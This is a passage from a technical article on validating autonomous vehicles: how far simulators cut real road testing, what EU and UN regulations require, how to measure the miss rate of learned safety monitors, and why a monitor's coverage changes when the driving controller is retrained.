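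| Correlation | Real tests needed with 1,000 additional simulated scenarios | Real tests needed with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 954 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 866 | 750 |
| 0.8 | 600 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 436 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 141 | 20 |

Because the saving depends on the square of the correlation, a mediocre simulator saves little, however many runs the testers add.

### Savings on real machines

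Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tried the method on real driving. Their simulator rebuilds a recorded drive and can generate new camera views if the simulated car leaves the recorded path. For 138 scenes at intersections, they compared the real distance to the nearest other vehicle with the distance in the rebuilt scene, and found a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 scenes that they ran only in the simulator reduced the variance of the estimated average distance by 83%. They calculate that the same precision would have taken 807 real scenes without the simulator. The number of simulated scenes was the main limit, since even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by only 85% with 781 scenes.

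The same method barely reduced the variance for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed commanded speeds in 200 real runs and their simulated counterparts. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then used some of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real result from the simulated result and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to about 0.62. They write that achieving the same gain without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the pairs used to train the function. When all 200 pairs are counted, the variance fell by 6%, which about 13 more real runs would also have achieved.

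In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply their method, SureSim, which uses prediction-powered inference, to a robot arm that picks up and moves toy kitchen items. Each run earns a score between 0 and 1 for partial or complete success. To bring the simulated scores closer to the real ones they were paired with, they averaged the simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one.

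| Learned controller and test | Correlation | Saving in real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose controller, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| The same controller without the hardest starting position | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows involve the same controller and the same simulator. The simulator correctly predicted that one starting position was harder than the rest, which was enough to produce a correlation of 0.59. Among the easier positions, its results didn't help predict which attempts would succeed. The correlation therefore depends on the mix of tests as well as the simulator. Testers who measure it on a mix of easy and very hard driving can't assume that it holds for ordinary driving alone.

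The saving of 25% is also well below the roughly 48% that the variance formula predicts for a correlation of 0.72, partly because Badithela and colleagues require confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. They criticise the intervals in *Sim2Val* because testers estimate the variance from the pairs themselves. If a small sample makes this estimate too low, the interval is too narrow. In a check where one simulator stood in for the real world, such intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew, though the check used only 400 held-out cases.

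SureSim's guarantee requires the paired and additional objects to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took the additional ones from a library of about 2,100 digital models, after removing kinds that had no real counterpart. They say a large collection of real objects with matching digital models would be better, but none exists. Car testers have a similar problem if they collect real road scenarios in one city and generate simulated ones for another.

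### Failures that happen only on the road

These applications estimate averages of quantities that vary from run to run, such as a distance or a score. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance, not rare extremes. Correlations may also be lower for dangerous events. Another of their experiments used a simulation with non-reactive traffic to predict the results of one with reactive traffic, which takes more computation. For the share of intersection scenes in which the time to collision fell below one second, the correlation was only about 0.43. That correlation alone would reduce the number of reactive-traffic runs needed by at most 18%.

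For rare failures, the correlation between simulated and real results depends on how many real failures the simulator reproduces and how many false alarms it adds. If it reproduces 80% of the real failures and shows as many failures overall as real testing does, the correlation is about 0.8. If it reproduces 80% but shows four times as many failures overall, the correlation drops to about 0.4, and the simulator reduces the real testing needed by 16%. Even with a correlation of 0.8, testers who want to know a failure rate to within 20% need about 35 real failures, compared with 96 without the simulator. At the American rate of traffic deaths, this reduces the test driving needed from 8.8 billion miles to 3.2 billion.

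Most testers will have no real failures among their pairs, and then they cannot estimate the correlation at all. They can still set a limit on the real failure rate. Every real failure is either one that the simulator also shows or one that it misses, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + probability that the car fails on the road but passes in the simulator

Testers can measure the simulated failure rate as precisely as they like, but they can estimate the last term, the share of scenarios in which the car fails on the road but passes in the simulator, only from the pairs. The failure-free rule applies to this term. If none of 500 pairs shows such a failure, the testers have 95% confidence that it happens in at most 0.6% of scenarios. So even if the simulated failure rate is one in a million, they can claim only that the real rate is below about one in 170.

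To bring the last term down to one in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 pairs without such a case. That is as many road scenarios as they would need without a simulator. One advantage of using the simulator is that a real failure does not end the test if the simulator also shows it, because the simulated failure rate already includes it.

Concentrating the real tests on dangerous situations helps only partly. If pedestrians step out from behind parked vans in 1% of scenarios, 500 pairs from those scenarios limit their contribution to the last term to 0.6% of 1%, or six in 100,000. But the simulator may also miss failures in the other 99%. If car-following makes up 90% of scenarios, limiting its contribution to one in 10,000 takes about 27,000 pairs of car-following. Testers can avoid driving these only if they have another reason to trust the simulator there, such as well-tested physics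 or long experience with similar cars.

### A limit on the gap in every state

Some control engineers try to bound the error of a model for every situation a machine can be in, instead of estimating an overall failure rate. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, start from a simple mathematical model of a machine and a detailed simulator with random disturbances. They look for a function γ such that, for every state x and control input u,

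|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(x, u)

They find it in four steps:

1. Choose sample states so close together that every possible state lies within a small distance of one of them.
2. From each sample state, apply each control input for one time step, repeat this many times in the simulator, and average the results.
3. Fit a function, such as a polynomial, that is as low as possible while staying above all the measured differences.
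4. Add a margin for the states between the samples and for the random error in the averages.

An engineer can then design a controller that works in the simple model even with disturbances up to γ. Sangeerth and colleagues did this for a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier controller, designed as if the simulator had no randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which by the failure-free rule limits its collision probability in the simulator to 0.3% from that starting point.

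The guarantee assumes that the controller chooses from a finite set of inputs, that the simulator's randomness has a known maximum variance, and that a small change in the state changes the next state by at most a proportionate amount. The last assumption is doubtful for a car whose tyres suddenly lose their grip. Sangeerth and colleagues use the simulated data to estimate the variance and how sensitive the next state is to changes in the current one, so the guarantee also depends on those estimates.

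They report that their bound holds with about 96% probability for the wheeled robot. Their proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one combination of state and input at a time, so the 96% seems to hold for each combination separately, not for all of them together. The guarantee also concerns the robot's average path, which can pass 20 centimetres from an obstacle even if some individual runs hit it.

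Despite the paper's title, γ measures the gap between a simple model and a simulator, not between a simulator and the world. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measurements with real data to future work. With real data, sampling would be a serious obstacle. The robot's state is only three numbers, its position and heading, but covering all its states as densely as they specify takes at least 4.9 million sample points. An end-to-end controller reacts to camera images, which contain far more numbers, and nobody could sample those in the same way.

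### What regulators require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation to check their safety concept, particularly in scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or a road. They must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario concerned, and how its results correlate with physical tests. A separate part of the regulation's third annex lists principles for assessing the credibility of the whole chain of simulation tools. UN rules for driver-assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, have an annex with almost the same title as that part.

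Under the EU regulation, simulation cannot replace the required physical tests. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of them, which includes lane keeping, lane changes and parking where the car's design domain includes them. These tests are spot checks. The lane-keeping test, for instance, must last at least five minutes. Even if those were five minutes of randomly chosen driving, a pass would only bound the failure rate at 36 per hour.

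Requiring validity for each scenario makes sense, since a simulator can be accurate for lane changes but poor for pedestrians at night. But the clause on correlation sets no minimum value. A high correlation in the tested scenarios is also weak evidence about failures that the simulator never produces.

The United Nations has now taken a similar approach. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International expected the regulation to take effect about a month after adoption and reported that it requires a system to perform at least as well as a competent human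 driver.

Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Their test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). Manufacturers must also monitor and report on their vehicles in service, which could supply the additional road data that Zhao and colleagues want for rechecking a simulator after deployment. A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for validation in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic. Guidance may provide the details of how assessors should judge a simulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes a draft that covers frameworks for simulation credibility.

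In August 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard for automated driving that takes effect on 1 July 2027. 肖 reports these dates but does not say what the standard requires of simulators. In the same interview, Sifakis contrasts China's rules and compliance tests with the United States, where manufacturers usually publish their own mileage figures and there is no clear rule for how these figures demonstrate safety. He accepts that China's approach may slow development but expects it to be an advantage in the long run.

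## How is the miss rate of an AI monitor measured?

The example car has a monitor that can override the controller and brake. If the monitor is a neural network, nobody can prove it correct either, so testers have to measure its miss rate, the share of hazardous situations in which it raises no timely alarm. This is hard to measure because a good controller produces very few hazardous situations.

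### What learned monitors look for

Some monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built such monitors for an emergency brake and for an end-to-end driving controller, both in the Carla simulator. In one version, a second network compresses each camera image and reconstructs it. The network learned to do this on familiar images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The monitor then calculates a p-value, the share of calibration images that were at least as strange as the new one.

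A monitor that raised an alarm at every low p-value would be too sensitive, so Cai and Koutsoukos combine the p-values of several images. In a simple version of their formula, a running product is multiplied by 0.5/√p for each image. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 by about 0.7, so it becomes large only if strange images keep coming. In their tests, the method detected heavy rain that misled the emergency brake, and lines that an attacker had painted on the road to steer the car off course.

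However, an unfamiliar input need not be dangerous. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), Lin, Dutta and colleagues trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings the cart moved very differently than it had in training, yet the pole stayed up. A familiar input can also be dangerous, as when a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on a familiar-looking street.

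Lin and colleagues therefore forecast violations directly. Their monitor predicts the machine's path, calculates how close that path comes to breaking a stated safety rule, and allows for the forecast's recent errors. They tested it on a small-scale car among fixed obstacles and on a race car among moving ones. In both tests they assumed the monitor knew every obstacle's exact position, which a camera-based monitor would not.

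Other monitors try to predict failures from the controller's uncertainty about its output, the activity inside its network, or its planned path.

### Misses against false alarms

A monitor usually produces a danger score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

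Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of failures and successes follow normal curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 has to flag 43% of the successes to catch 95% of the failures, and one with an AUROC of 0.70 has to flag 82%.

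Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, evaluated learned monitors using an end-to-end planner called VAD and nuScenes, a public collection of recordings of real drives in Boston and Singapore. Under their main definition, the planner failed if its planned path strayed more than two metres on average from the human driver's path over the next three seconds, or hit something the human avoided. This happened in 1,606 of 5,119 frames.

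Monitors that looked for unfamiliar images or scene representations scored 0.50 and 0.53, about as well as guessing. Monitors trained on examples of failure did much better:

| What counted as a failure | Share of frames | AUROC using the planner's internal activity | AUROC using the car's motion, the route command and the planned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path far from the human's, or a new collision | 31% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
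| Path touches the road boundary where the human's did not | 15% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Path comes within a metre of another road user | 13% | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Access to the planner's internal activity did not clearly improve the monitors once they had the planned path and the car's motion. The monitors were weakest at predicting close encounters with other road users, which are the failures nearest to an accident.

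If the best monitor flags the 20% of frames with the highest scores, the failure rate among the remaining frames is 17%, compared with 31% across all frames. About 700 of the 1,606 failures are still unflagged, a miss rate of 43%. Even a perfect monitor would have missed 36%, because there were more failures than flags. The 43% therefore depends partly on the choice to flag 20% of frames. It also includes many frames in which the planner merely drove faster or slower than the human.

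A monitor can also get a high AUROC just by recognizing situations in which failures are common. VAD's heading was often wrong in turns but rarely on straight roads, so a monitor that used only the route command, such as "turn left", reached an AUROC of 0.80 for this failure. When the comparison was limited to sharp bends, all the monitors did about as well as guessing.

### From camera frames to hazardous episodes

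Advani and colleagues scored single frames, as many studies do, and no car ever drove the paths that VAD planned. Rates per frame are hard to translate into driving. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per frame means 180 alarms an hour if each flagged frame counts separately, but only six if the flagged frames come in unbroken runs of three seconds. Passengers would notice the difference, but the rate per frame is the same in both cases.

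Misses have the same problem. Suppose every hazard lasts three seconds, or 30 frames. One monitor flags only the last ten frames of each hazard, and another flags every frame of one hazard in three and none of the others. Both detect a third of the hazardous frames. At 50 kilometres an hour, the first monitor raises its alarm 14 metres before the collision. The car needs all of that distance to brake, so with any delay in switching to the fallback, the alarm always comes too late and the first monitor in effect misses every hazard, while the second misses two in three.

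Testers should therefore count hazardous episodes. An episode begins when the car will have an accident unless something intervenes, and the monitor catches it only if the alarm comes while the fallback can still prevent the accident. If switching takes half a second, the alarm in the example car must come at least 21 metres before the pedestrian. Cai and Koutsoukos report detection delays of under a second for their emergency-braking tests. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers up to 14 metres in that time, so whether the alarm comes soon enough depends on how early the rain begins to cause braking errors.

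*EvoEye* (2026) scores monitors of the Apollo driving system both per frame and per scenario, with thresholds chosen to target false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. If scenarios lasted 30 seconds and the monitor checked ten frames a second, a 1% rate would mean about one false alarm an hour when measured per scenario, but 360 an hour when measured per frame.

An episode is easier to define for a machine that follows a fixed line than for one on a city street, which has no such line. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes NASA work on an unmanned aircraft that a camera-based network guides down the middle of a runway. The work combines a statistical analysis framework, SYSAI, with a monitoring architecture that can also act to reduce the risk, and it aims to meet the assurance objectives in European guidelines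 for machine learning in aviation. The paper presents a method for building a safety argument, and its abstract reports no measured miss rate. The task would suit such a measurement, though, because an episode could begin whenever the aircraft is on course to leave a fixed strip around the centreline.

Testers also have to establish what would have happened without the monitor. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the alarm may have been right or unnecessary. Testers can instead have the monitor record its alarms without acting on them. Whenever a safety driver takes over, they can then simulate what would have happened in the next few seconds if the driver had not. Hazards that neither the driver nor the monitor noticed are not counted, so the measured miss rate is too low.

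### Hazards are the sample

Only hazards give the monitor a chance to miss one. A thousand hours of uneventful driving provide a good estimate of the false-alarm rate and no information about the miss rate. The failure-free rule from earlier applies, with hazards in place of scenarios:

| Claimed miss rate, 95% confidence | Hazards needed, all caught | Miles, at one hazard per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
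| at most 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| at most 5% | 59 | 590,000 |
| at most 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |

The 100 test cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined would cover 3 million miles in about seven weeks. If developers then improve the controller so that it creates a hazard only once in 100,000 miles, the same test takes well over a year. Hazards from the old controller may not be much use either, because the new controller creates different kinds.

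At a given false alarm rate, the rarer hazards are, the more false alarms there are for each real hazard. A car that averages 25 miles an hour and meets one hazard every 10,000 miles meets one every 400 hours. A monitor that raises one false alarm an hour would therefore raise 400 for each real hazard.

### Staged and simulated hazards

Most testers stage hazards on a track or generate them in a simulator rather than wait for 299 real ones. They can pull a dummy pedestrian into the road 299 times within days, while encountering 299 real hazards would take millions of miles of driving.

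Testers may include far more hazards than ordinary driving contains, because the miss rate is measured only on hazards, but the mix of hazards has to match the mix in real driving. Suppose the monitor misses one in 1,000 ordinary hazards but one in five when a low sun blinds the camera, and low sun accounts for 5% of real hazards. Its real miss rate is then about 1.1%. If the testers stage all 299 hazards under a cloudy sky, the monitor has a 74% chance of catching every one, in which case the testers will report a miss rate of at most 1%.

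To avoid this, they need to know how often each type of hazard occurs on real roads, and they can learn that only from real hazards or near misses. The weights are shares of hazards, which can differ greatly from shares of driving.

A monitor that is trained on real images to detect unfamiliar inputs may flag every simulated image. It would then sound the alarm in every simulated hazard and appear to have a miss rate of zero. Testers can detect this by running the monitor on simulated drives without hazards, where it would sound the alarm just as often.

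### Conformal calibration

Testers can also use their hazards to set the alarm threshold, instead of testing a monitor whose threshold somebody has already chosen. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this with conformal prediction, a method that draws conclusions from how a new case ranks among earlier ones. With 99 hazards, it works like this:

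1. Choose a danger score that the monitor can calculate in time, such as how close its forecast brings another car.
2. Collect 99 hazardous episodes that the developers did not use to train the monitor.
3. For each episode, record the highest danger score the monitor gave while there was still time to act.
4. Set the alarm threshold at the lowest of these 99 scores.

A new hazard goes undetected only if its score is lower than all 99. If the new hazard comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it comes last is 1 in 100. The only assumption is that the 100 hazards are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so the result holds however good or bad the danger score is.

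When a monitor is calibrated to limit its miss rate, a poor danger score leads to more false alarms rather than more misses. Luo and colleagues showed this with a robot gripper that had to pick up simulated objects. With a sensible score, calibration for a 5% miss rate gave 5% misses and 11% false alarms, and calibration for a 10% miss rate gave 10% misses and 4% false alarms. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the monitor raised false alarms in at least 90% of the successful attempts.

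Calibrating on too few hazards has a similar effect. With n calibration hazards, a method of this kind that aims for a miss rate of ε must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. For example, aiming for a 1% miss rate with 30 hazards means false alarms in at least 69% of safe situations.

### An average over calibrations

The 1% from 99 hazards is an average. If many teams each collected 99 hazards and set a threshold in this way, their monitors would have an average miss rate of 1%, but some teams would be unlucky. A team whose 99 hazards all happened to be easy to recognise would set the threshold too high. According to Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, the true rate varies from one calibration to the next according to a beta distribution. In this case, the probability that it exceeds 1% is

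0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37

So 37% of the teams would have a monitor that misses more than 1% of hazards, and 5% would have one that misses more than 3%.

For a bound that holds with 95% confidence, at most 5% of teams may end up above 1%. If the threshold is again the lowest score, this requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n is 299, the same number as under the failure-free rule. With more hazards, testers can place the threshold higher and accept a few misses in the calibration set:

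| Calibration hazards | Threshold | Average miss rate | Calibrations with a miss rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | lowest score | 1.0% | 37% |
| 299 | lowest score | 0.3% | 5% |
| 999 | tenth-lowest score | 1.0% | 46% |
| 999 | fifth-lowest score | 0.5% | 3% |

The third row shows that even with more hazards, the average miss rate is not an upper limit on the miss rate of each calibration. But more hazards do lower the miss rates of unlucky calibrations, and only 5% of the calibrations in this row have a miss rate above about 1.6%.

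For a 5% miss rate, conformal calibration needs at least 19 hazards, about a third of the 59 that the failure-free rule requires. Luo and colleagues report a larger reduction, from about 600 hazards to about 30, because they compare their method with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires more data than necessary when events are rare, as it did for crashes. Lindemann and colleagues give two formulas for turning the average into a bound. For a 1% miss rate at 95% confidence, these require roughly 15,000 and 1,700 hazards, compared with 299 from the exact calculation.

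Whether an average miss rate is enough depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues argue that a single driver has little reason to care whether the misses are correlated, because one driver will rarely face more than one collision. They concede that a company with a large fleet may be less reassured. All its cars would share one threshold, so an unlucky calibration would affect every car. A regulator who approves a fleet should therefore ask for the bound.

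The tests used real drives from nuScenes and from the ride-hailing company Lyft. The monitor forecast how other road users would move, and a hazard occurred when one of them came too close to the car. The distance measure treated road users in the car's direction of travel as closer than those equally far away to the side. The calibration sets contained about 50 to 70 hazards. Across 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

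Luo and colleagues also describe the variation between divisions as very low. On the Lyft data, the standard deviation was 3.7 percentage points at a target of 6% (a variance of 0.0014) and 3.1 points at a target of 2%, more than the target itself. Part of this variation comes from the limited number of hazards in each test set, but the results give little reason to trust any one calibration to hit its target.

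The nuScenes recordings last just over five hours. They can contain more than 50 hazards only if a hazard is something ordinary, such as a car that comes rather close. If serious hazards occur once every 400 hours, the recordings probably contain none. The experiment confirms that the calibration works for common events, but a developer would still have to collect examples of rare ones.

Lin and colleagues use an adaptive version of conformal prediction that does not assume exchangeability. The monitor widens its safety margin after each wrong forecast and narrows it after each correct one, so that over a long run a chosen share of forecasts, say 95%, is correct even if conditions change. This share covers all time steps, so if 1% of them are hazardous, the forecasts could be wrong in every hazardous step and still be correct 95% of the time.

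### Bounding the monitor's disagreement with ground truth

Bensalem and colleagues propose a two-level guarantee for the monitor described earlier, which sorts the network's past decisions into boxes of good and bad behaviour. For each box, testers would use the known cases inside it to bound the probability that its verdict on a new case is wrong. They would also bound the probability that the monitor as a whole is wrong about whether a new input lies in one of the confirmed boxes. Both bounds would hold with a stated confidence. Bensalem and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the bounds into a single statement about the network's errors in operation.

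The first level could take a lot of data. By the failure-free rule, 30 cases in a box, all correct, put an upper bound of about 10% on its error rate, and a bound of 1% takes 299. These should be new cases, since the developers used the old ones to set the box's boundaries. A monitor with 1,000 boxes would need about 300,000 new cases for the 1% bound, and more if all the bounds have to hold at once.

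Even a complete version of the guarantee would not directly limit the miss rate, because it averages over all inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 is hazardous. A monitor that never raises an alarm then disagrees with the ground truth only once in 10,000 inputs, although it misses every hazard. To limit the miss rate to 1% in this way, testers would have to show that the monitor disagrees with the ground truth at most once in a million inputs. That takes about 3 million randomly drawn inputs with no disagreements, and false alarms count as disagreements just as misses do. Around 300 of those inputs would be hazardous, and testers who measured the miss rate on hazardous inputs alone would need only those 300.

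## Does adding a monitor reduce the testing a controller needs?

Suppose the example car's controller creates a hazard once in 10,000 miles, and its monitor has a coverage of 99%, meaning that it averts 99 of every 100 hazards. The car then has an accident once in a million miles. To show this directly with 95% confidence, testers would have to drive 3 million miles without an accident. Testing the two components separately looks far cheaper, since

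accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

By the failure-free rule, about 30,000 miles without a hazard limit the hazard rate to one in 10,000 miles, and 299 staged hazards, all averted, limit the share that gets past the monitor to 1%. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so together they support the product with only 90%. For 95% overall, testers could use 97.5% for each, which takes about 37,000 miles and 368 hazards.)

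Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) describe this argument in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* and say it appeals mainly because developers retrain their controllers often. If the monitor stays the same, developers would have to repeat only the 30,000 miles for each new version. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution illusory because the monitor's coverage depends on the controller.

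The formula is correct if the coverage refers to the hazards this controller creates in real driving. But collecting 299 of those hazards takes about 3 million miles, as many as the direct test. The two tests are effectively the same, since a car that drives 3 million miles without an accident has averted about 300 hazards. Testers save miles only by using other hazards, which they have staged, simulated or recorded with an earlier version of the controller.

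A good monitor makes the car more likely to pass the direct test, but the test is just as long.

### Coverage depends on the controller

In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) study systems in which a checker looks for errors in a main program. They argue that checkers are just as hard to assess as redundant programs. Engineers had learned from experiments like Knight and Leveson's not to assume that redundant programs fail independently, but they were less suspicious of checkers, because checkers are usually simple and do something quite different from the programs they check.

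One of their examples is a program that calculates the sine of a number, with a checker that raises an alarm if the result is greater than 1. The checker always catches a fault that makes the program return 1.2, but the same checker never catches one that makes it return 0.3 instead of 0.5. A checker's coverage can therefore be stated only for a particular program or mix of programs.

For a car, ignoring this can cause a large error. The next table reuses the three kinds of scenario from the earlier example, with each failure now counted as a hazard that a monitor could still avert, and adds invented figures for coverage.

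| Scenario | Share of scenarios | Chance that the controller creates a hazard | Monitor coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 90% | 1 in 1 million | 99.9% |
| Turning across traffic | 9% | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |

The monitor's average coverage over ordinary driving is 99.7%. The controller creates 11.8 hazards per million scenarios, so multiplying that rate by the fraction the monitor misses gives a prediction of 0.03 accidents per million. The true figure is 1.0, about 30 times as high, because most of the hazards involve pedestrians, and the monitor handles those worst.

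Popov and Strigini express this error as a covariance. In simplified notation, let h be the chance of a hazard in a given scenario and c the monitor's coverage there, and let H and C be their averages over the operational profile. Then

accident probability = H × (1 − C) − covariance of h and c

In the table, the covariance is negative because coverage is lowest where hazards are most likely. If coverage were highest there instead, the covariance would be positive and multiplication would overestimate the accident rate. Testers usually don't know the sign, so they can't treat the product as an upper or a lower bound.

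Weighting each kind of scenario by its share of hazards avoids the error and gives the true coverage of 91%. But retraining the controller changes those shares.

Suppose a controller creates 100 hazards per million miles, of which the monitor averts 99 and the other causes an accident. Retraining removes 90 of those 99 and changes nothing else. The controller now creates a tenth as many hazards, but the monitor's coverage has dropped from 99% to 90% and there is still one accident per million miles. A developer who assumed that coverage was still 99% would claim one accident per 10 million miles. If retraining also adds one hazard per million miles that the monitor misses, the controller creates 11 hazards per million miles instead of 100, but the car has twice as many accidents as before.

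Removing hazards can therefore lower the coverage without making the car less safe. The car becomes less safe only if the new controller fails somewhere the old one didn't. According to Popov and Strigini, an improvement is certain in advance to help only if it corrects some failures and introduces no new ones. A developer can't promise this for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in any situation.

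A cautious developer might use the monitor's lowest coverage in any class of scenario, here 90%, so that the mix of classes no longer matters, but the coverage within a class can also change. A retrained controller may drive past parked vans faster, which leaves the monitor less time to stop for the same pedestrian. Smaller classes don't solve the problem. Popov and Strigini point out that for one exact situation and one exact fault, a checker either works or doesn't, so some of the smallest classes would have a coverage of zero. In principle, a new controller could move the overall coverage to any value from 0% to 100%. Popov and Strigini think the extremes are unlikely, but they expect anyone who applies a coverage figure to a new setting to explain how wrong it could be.

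The same reasoning applies to fault injection, in which engineers deliberately put faults into a system and count how many its checkers catch. Popov and Strigini accept the resulting coverage estimate for computer errors caused by cosmic rays, because engineers can expose the computer to stronger radiation of the same kind, which makes faults more frequent without changing their mix. They reject it for design faults, because the injected faults may have nothing in common with the real ones. The same problem arises when a tester distorts a learned controller's steering commands to create hazards. The test can still expose weaknesses in the monitor, but it measures coverage of the tester's distortions, which may differ from the controller's own errors.

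### A better controller in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the Carla simulator. Their controller was an end-to-end network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and they saved a copy at each of five stages of training. The monitor had no learned parts. It compared successive scans from a simulated lidar, which the controller did not use, to track the objects ahead and estimate their relative speed. From this it calculated the braking distance and when to make an emergency stop.

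Each version of the controller ran in the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered every combination of 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random variations. At the easiest level, the city contained 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles. The other three levels doubled the number of pedestrians, other vehicles, or both.

The cars first drove every scenario without the monitor until they crashed or reached their destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so much that it never met the hazard, leaving the monitor's response to it untested. They calculated coverage as the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

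The two controllers with the lowest crash rates came from stages 2 and 5. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for stage 2 and the second for stage 5.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
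| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |
| Average | 0.60 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.154 → 0.174 |

At every traffic level, the controller's own crash rate fell, by 31% on average, while the crash rate of the complete car rose, by 13% on average. A developer who had measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, 39% below the actual rate.

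After training, the car was still clearly safer at stage 5 than at stage 1, when the controller crashed 0.96 times per kilometre by itself and 0.26 times with the monitor. But the controller and monitor together were safest at stage 2, and a developer who looked only at the controller would have released the stage 5 version.

(The crash rates with the monitor are themselves products of the controller's crash rate and one minus the coverage. Here the multiplication is legitimate, because Terrosi and colleagues measured the coverage separately for each version, on the crashes of that version.)

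The study reports no confidence intervals, but the drop in coverage is far too large to be due to chance. The rise in the complete car's crash rate is less certain. If all 600 runs at each traffic level ended in a crash, and the runs were independent, the rise would be at most 1.6 standard errors at any single level and about 2.4 for the average. Chance could therefore explain the rise at any single level, but is unlikely to explain the average rise.

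Terrosi and colleagues stress that their cars were immature. Even at the easiest level, the best controller crashed about every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor. They needed frequent crashes to get enough data, and they don't expect their figures to apply to real cars. In their view, the experiment shows that a safety argument may not assume such surprises are rare or impossible, but it doesn't prove whether they are common or rare. All five controllers came from a single course of training, and the researchers suggest repeating the training to find out how often coverage falls.

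The evidence also comes entirely from a simulator with a simplified lidar, so the coverage figures have their own simulation bias. One simulated example is enough to refute the assumption that coverage never changes, but it doesn't show how much coverage would change in a real car.

The experiment favoured the monitor in one respect, because in the replay it could prevent crashes but never cause them. On a real road, another vehicle may hit a car that brakes hard for no reason. A better controller might also learn bold manoeuvres that would be safe without the monitor but cause it to brake at a dangerous moment.

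Terrosi and colleagues ask whether coverage would fall even further if developers used the monitor's alarms to train the controller. This is plausible, because a controller penalised for every alarm learns to avoid the hazards the monitor recognises but gets no such penalty for the hazards the monitor misses.

Although the monitor in this experiment had its own sensor and fixed rules, its coverage still fell. Learned monitors may be more vulnerable. Some of those described earlier take the controller's planned path or internal activity as input, so retraining the controller changes both what they receive and the hazards they must catch.

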